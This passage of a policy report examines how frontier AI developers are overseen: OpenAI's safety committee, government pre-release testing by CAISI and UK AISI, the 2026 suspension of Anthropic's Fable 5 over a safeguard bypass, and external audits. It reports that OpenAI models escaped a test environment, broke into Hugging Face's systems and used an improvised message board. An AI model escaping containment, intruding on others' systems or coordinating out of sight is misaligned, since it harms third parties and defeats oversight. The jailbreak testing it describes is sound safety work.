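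Kolter has no vote on the for-profit board, but his committee can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models". The committee can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter is an observer only in the for-profit boardroom, and he can take what he learns there to a committee that has a veto.

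| | Director | Investor's board observer | Chair of OpenAI's safety committee, on the for-profit board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Broad, by law | What the contract grants | What directors regularly receive, plus any further safety and security information they get |
| Vote on the board | Yes | No | No |
| Duty of loyalty | To the company | Normally none to the company | To the nonprofit and its mission |
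| Power to stop a release | By voting with other directors | None | Through the safety committee |

The arrangement avoids some weaknesses of an investor's seat. Kolter answers to a nonprofit whose stated mission is to benefit humanity, and if the for-profit board settles a matter without him, his committee can still halt the release. But he is largely entitled to see only what the for-profit directors receive, so if managers never tell them about a problem, he will not learn of it through the seat alone. The nonprofit can also ask for access to OpenAI's models and employees where it reasonably needs them, which could uncover such problems if the committee knows what to ask for.

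An incident in 2026 raised doubts about this. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, noted that OpenAI staff had seen AI agents using an improvised message board as early as May but had not grasped its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that the committee's members are part-time board members.

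In September the group also noted that every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on the for-profit board as well, so the other members of his committee were directors of the company whose releases they could halt. OpenAI had promised that a second director would serve only on the nonprofit board within a year of the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He too will be a nonvoting observer on the for-profit board. Christiano also advises CAISI, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

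There is very little evidence on whether board observer seats of this kind make AI safer. The most direct comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's case, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed releases "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. The group could not establish which models these were or what the committee was worried about, so it is hard to tell how much harm the delays prevented. It is also unclear from the testimony what the seat on the for-profit board contributed, because OpenAI's managers knew that the committee could halt a release if they did not answer its questions. A board observer whose requests were not backed by a veto could ask for the same data, but the company could release the model before providing it.

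## Government testers before release

Government testers see more of an AI model than a board observer does, but less of the company that built it. They can spend months attacking an unreleased model and its safeguards, and they talk directly to the engineers who fix the weaknesses they find, but they do not attend the meeting where executives set a launch date.

### How a test works

Government testers get access to a model through an agreement with its developer. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they made no provision for telling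 the public about the results. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with three more developers, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. NIST did not list the evaluations, so the total gives little indication of how many came early enough to affect a launch.

The developer then hands over the model, often in several versions. Testers want one without safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is unable to help with an attack or has only learned to decline. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected one and refine it against the others. It also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known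 weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. OpenAI let UK AISI read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Real attackers have none of these advantages, so testers can find flaws that an outsider might never find. This helps the developer, but the testers' success is a poor guide to how easily a criminal could do the same.

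Some US government tests take place in classified settings, where experts from other agencies can take part. Those agencies also give regular feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. A finding can therefore reach national security officials without passing through the developer.

Companies give testers different amounts of time. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting with OpenAI's team about once a week. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. Both companies concluded that ongoing work was more valuable than a single examination. Anthropic explained that outsiders need time to learn a system well enough to find its more complex flaws.

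The testers report privately to the developer, whose engineers strengthen the safeguards, and the testers then attack the new version. They may repeat this several times. The developer decides whether to release the model, and it does not have to wait for another round of testing.

### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

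An attack on a real organisation involves many steps across many machines, so UK AISI also built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network. UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

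These tests could make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

The tests could also understate the danger. UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

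A month later UK AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Anyone still relying on the April results would have thought that current AI couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

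UK AISI made no public recommendations to Anthropic, but it advised other organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs, because more models with these abilities were likely to follow. Publishing a finding can help people protect themselves even if it puts no pressure on the developer.

### Findings that led to fixes

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and kept attacking it after its release in July 2025. The team found two security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but with further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported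 this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Early access had helped the team understand how the product worked, but the fix came after customers had started using it. A test that ended at launch would probably have missed the problem.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse also led to changes before release. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Between May and August 2025, they gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its usage policies, and retrained some of its filters. By the end, UK AISI could still defeat the full set of safeguards, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

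CAISI and UK AISI examined the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before and after Anthropic released the models in 2025. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. One attack exposed a problem that a patch would not have fixed, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Anthropic did not date the fixes, so it is hard to know how many were in place at launch.

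The companies published both accounts on 12 September 2025 and chose what to include. The testers supported the accounts. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute welcomed both posts.

Neither company described a finding that led it to postpone or cancel a release, so their accounts don't show how a developer would respond to a danger it could not fix in time.

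### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models.

The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not define the term further, so a developer cannot tell from the published text whether its model is covered. But the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

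Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the government can examine it for up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, the government could have it from 1 March, two months before the public.

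But 30 days is the maximum, so the text would also allow a two-day examination. An earlier plan proposed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. That is closer to the roughly three months UK AISI spent on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025.

Section 3 rules out mandatory licensing and does not set out what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous. Officials can warn the developer, but they would have to use another law to stop a release.

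The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are broader, and it has also tested OpenAI's models for chemical and biological dangers. But the order does not mention CAISI and gives CAISI's parent institute only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service identified further gaps that could open if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short.

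The analysis on Mondaq suggested that participation could be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declined would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Events in June gave developers reason to take that risk seriously. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to halt access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, as AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

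CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models early, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not grant approval for private companies' releases.

Both accounts can be true, since a company may comply with a request that officials have no formal right to enforce. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, developers kept formal authority over their releases while the administration acquired some real authority. The testers gained no real authority directly, but a developer has more reason to listen to testers who brief officials who can do more than give advice.

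### Who learns the results

Test results reach the developer and parts of the government. In the United States, few have reached anyone else since June 2026. That month Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

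The White House also shared the new framework only with a group of companies. On 3 August an official announced that the government had completed it on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

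The next day officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Even some industry participants felt they had received little guidance on how it would work, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. They did learn that the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though officials were considering including them later.

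Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government's first response ran to 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found revealed very little. In September the two sides reached an agreement on the request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

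| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

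The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later. A court could decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

The people running the tests have also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a November story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is still formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it prominence and money.

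CAISI needs more money and stable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI examines, has called for strengthening it in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

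A tester who can contact the White House can more easily escalate a finding to people with authority, but she also becomes more dependent on them. If they decide to do nothing and she cannot publish, few others will learn of the problem.

### Should the government keep its tests secret?

Secrecy protects the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could keep a model below the threshold by training it to do badly on them while leaving its hacking skills intact. Criminals could also use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal or misuse, and rival governments could use it to see how far ahead American companies are.

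The government has reasons to hide the names of trusted partners too. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. Companies might share less information if they expected officials to publish it, and a list of organisations with early access to powerful models would help anyone hoping to steal a model. Defenders of the secrecy also told Mitchell that the framework was still evolving.

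These arguments are weaker for the programme's rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that "there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", but he saw none for hiding how the programme works. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a test lasts, which agencies receive the results or whether a developer must respond to them.

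Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of early access cannot find out why. Officials could favour a well-connected company without anyone outside noticing. In September, Congress also had to consider whether to extend legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. A related government clearinghouse for software flaws depended on those protections, but the administration had not published the clearinghouse's terms either.

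The secrecy can also hinder safety research. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI and outside evaluators published long accounts of what had gone wrong. Protect Democracy points out that neither developers nor evaluators could know whether the government's tests would catch the same failure. They might duplicate the government's work, or each assume that somebody else was checking.

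The objections came from across the political spectrum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned of a loss of public trust. Its signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

Reports on what individual models can do help defenders prepare, but they may also draw attackers to a model. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview suggests that a government can manage this risk. The report gave scores and the limits of its tests without explaining how to repeat the attacks, and Anthropic was restricting who could use the model at the time. A similar report on a model that anyone could download would be riskier, because the developer could no longer control who used it.

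Publishing the rules would make testers more effective even if every result stayed secret. If a published rule required a developer to respond to each serious finding within two weeks, for example, a legislator could ask whether it had done so. When both the rules and the results are secret, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that fixed every problem from one that ignored the testers or never submitted its model.

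### How Washington restricted UK AISI's access

The leading developers that UK AISI tests are American, and it has depended on their consent from the start. In September 2026 it emerged that UK AISI also needed the US government's consent.

Early that month Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing. Only selected American organisations could use it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that UK AISI could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

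On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, a senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

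That reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems too, and each additional organisation that has the model before those flaws are fixed adds a chance of theft or misuse. UK AISI could still test before release if the Americans finish early enough, but if the American tests run until launch, it can start only after the model is public.

The developer then loses a second team of testers when changes are easiest to make. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on safeguards that OpenAI was also testing itself. Britain also loses time. UK AISI used its results on Mythos Preview to tell organisations how to protect themselves, and it cannot do that for a model it has not tested.

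The US government reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in the Straits Times and based on a Telegraph article of 11 October, reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. By then the three models had been on sale for almost three weeks. The reversal allowed developers to share future models with UK AISI but did not require them to.

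UK AISI lost access because a government with far more power over the developers asked them to end it. Both companies had publicly praised UK AISI's work a year earlier, so dissatisfaction with the testers was not the reason. UK AISI had no enforceable legal right to the models.

A proposed American law could make access harder to withdraw, at least for American testers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary scheme with mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The act would not directly benefit UK AISI, which might have to wait until the NSA had finished.

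## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. Neither Amazon nor the testers who had examined the model before launch had the power to stop Anthropic from selling it. But the day after Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the White House, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide.

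### Before the launch

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos models to find and fix software flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. Anthropic did not say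 whether any tester had advised a delay.

Some officials already wanted restrictions. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reported that officials then considered export controls but held back when Anthropic ended the company's access. The NSA was still pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

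It is less clear whether anyone asked Anthropic to postpone the launch. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. That could refer to the days after 9 June, since *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes officials trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw the export of Fable 5 as a security threat.

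### From Amazon's finding to a binding order

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

Accounts differ on how the finding came up. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else, while a person familiar with the company's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If the first account is right, the finding reached people with authority partly by luck.

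Officials had reasons to take Jassy's warning seriously. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government acted on the warning. Others could also check the finding, unlike a tester's general impression. The White House consulted the NSA about it, and officials felt they had "proof".

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June and then spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in three calls. Amodei argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

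The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

### A narrow flaw or a threat to national security?

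The government was worried because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, hundreds of millions of people might be able to use hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which could take a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the suspected use of Mythos by a group linked to China was a further motive.

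Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models if the government applied the same standard to all of them.

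After two more weeks of work, Anthropic gave stronger evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case the bypass had also led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Nobody disputed that the bypass worked, but Amazon's demonstration alone could not settle the argument over how much it mattered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down, but other researchers could repeat its comparison with older models. The comparison is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might find next, and officials could reasonably have seen an early bypass as a warning.

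But withdrawing Fable 5 also took a useful tool away from cybersecurity defenders. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order for this reason, Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*.

### CAISI and the return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

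CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Press accounts of 12 June mention the NSA reviewing Amazon's findings but not CAISI. CAISI's known role in the dispute was therefore to check the new safeguards, which gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a technical reason to lift the order, though the decision was still his.

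Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government could choose who used it. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use it without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

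Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Executive Order 14409 had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic also promised to give the government important new models and their safeguards before release, assign staff to work alongside government testers, report significant jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for research. After the dispute, the testers had better access but still no right to block a release.

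### Using an export law to recall a model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

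It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, without ever receiving the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

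The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this is probably not enough. Users can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on their computers, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude that version. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

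Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. American criminals could misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals could, but the order restricted only foreigners. It removed the risk from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones and so cut off both. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans without fixing the flaw. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the model, which may have slowed the repair.

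The law did let officials act quickly. They could not have passed a new statute in a day, and if the bypass had been as serious as they feared, waiting would have been dangerous. But they took 18 days to lift the order, though Sacks had said the dispute should be "easily resolved". Anthropic's customers lost the model with almost no notice.

Other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order. The government had not said how serious a jailbreak had to be, and it allowed other models that could produce the same results to stay on the market. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first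 criterion. A shared scale would make decisions easier to predict, but a government would have good reason not to rely on one written by the companies it oversees.

It was also hard to hold anyone to account. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Duncan reported on 18 June that the government had given no official explanation. That day two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done and how it distinguished Anthropic's models from others. MLex (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left a court little to decide.

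Secrecy also made the motive for the order harder to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military use of its models. The law firm Steptoe noted that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security.

Anthropic protested, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would serve Anthropic's interests, since it had just lost its main product to one with few of those qualities, but it would also give the government permanent power over the company's releases.

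### GPT-5.6 and the NSA's private reviews

The government intervened earlier in OpenAI's next launch. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. It describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

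OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. A Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026) went further, describing officials as approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", but called it the best route to a wider release within weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The public launch followed two days later.

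This was less disruptive than the order against Anthropic because OpenAI's customers did not suddenly lose a model they relied on. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which had refused a similar request, so the government did not need to threaten OpenAI openly.

In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or say what would have happened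 if a developer had refused.

The same report suggests that the government's influence has limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

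### Do the testers still lack authority?

Government testers formally have access without control, but their actual influence depends on who listens to them. The NSA has had access to officials who were willing to use export controls, and if those officials usually follow its advice, it has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. CAISI's influence is harder to see. UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before launch, but it answers to a different government and had no power over the American order.

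Nothing requires the Commerce Department to act on what its testers find, so it could still issue no order even if CAISI found a much worse flaw than Amazon's.

The Fable 5 case could also make developers let fewer outsiders look for flaws, now that they have seen one finding lead to a sudden recall. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Anthropic responded by promising the government more access, and it invited independent researchers to report jailbreaks once Fable 5 returned. But it was trying to get its models back on sale, so its response is weak evidence of how developers will behave under less pressure.

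## External auditors

Before Claude Fable 5 went on sale, government testers spent weeks trying to get past its safeguards. An external auditor may also want to know whether the company follows its own safety rules. To find out, the auditor may need training logs, the minutes of the meeting where the company approved the release, and an interview with an engineer who objected to it.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

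An accurate test of one model can still give the wrong impression of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer runs many models, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the flagship may miss a riskier model. The developer may also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help with them when a larger system splits them into steps. Strong security on the public service doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights from a poorly protected research server and running them without the service's filters.

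To avoid these mistakes, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Computing power that nobody can account for may mean that the company has done an undisclosed training run, or that managers don't know what their staff are doing. Governance records and interviews help an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a safety assessment deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the launch date.

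At the end of 2025, most outside assessments covered only models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Developers contribute to the problem by making many claims that are too vague for anyone to verify.

### From contract to publication

Suppose a developer tells its customers that only 12 employees can copy its model's weights, and a bank asks for independent confirmation. The developer and an auditor first agree on the scope of the audit: the claim to check, the systems to examine and any exclusions. If they limit the scope to the main data centre, the developer could pass the audit while less protected copies of the weights are stored elsewhere.

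The contract sets the auditor's access, duty of confidentiality and right to publish. These terms vary, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an undemanding auditor.

During the examination, the auditor may have to work on a monitored laptop or in a room on the developer's premises. She sets the standard for a pass in advance, so that she cannot adjust it to fit the results, but she chooses her own methods. She might compare the 12 names with the access logs, ask engineers how they would get a copy in an emergency, and hire a specialist to try to steal one. If the developer refuses, without a good reason, to show her the logs, she should count the refusal against it, as auditors in other industries do.

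The developer next reads a draft, and can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the developer's objections and the auditor's replies. The developer also learns of any unfavorable findings at this stage, while it can still dispute them or fix the problems. Fixing them is good for safety, but readers of the published version may learn only that the developer passed.

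The auditor's final report should state the audit's scope, what was excluded and why, her conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve. It should also list any access the developer denied her. The developer could then publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

### The four assurance levels

A conclusion such as "no serious problems found" means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor trusts much of what the company tells her at the lowest level, but assumes at the highest that the company may be trying to deceive her.

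| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
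| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of several systems; samples of training logs and data; incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for deliberate underperformance by the model; checking that the audited model is the one in use | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own rules for this release |
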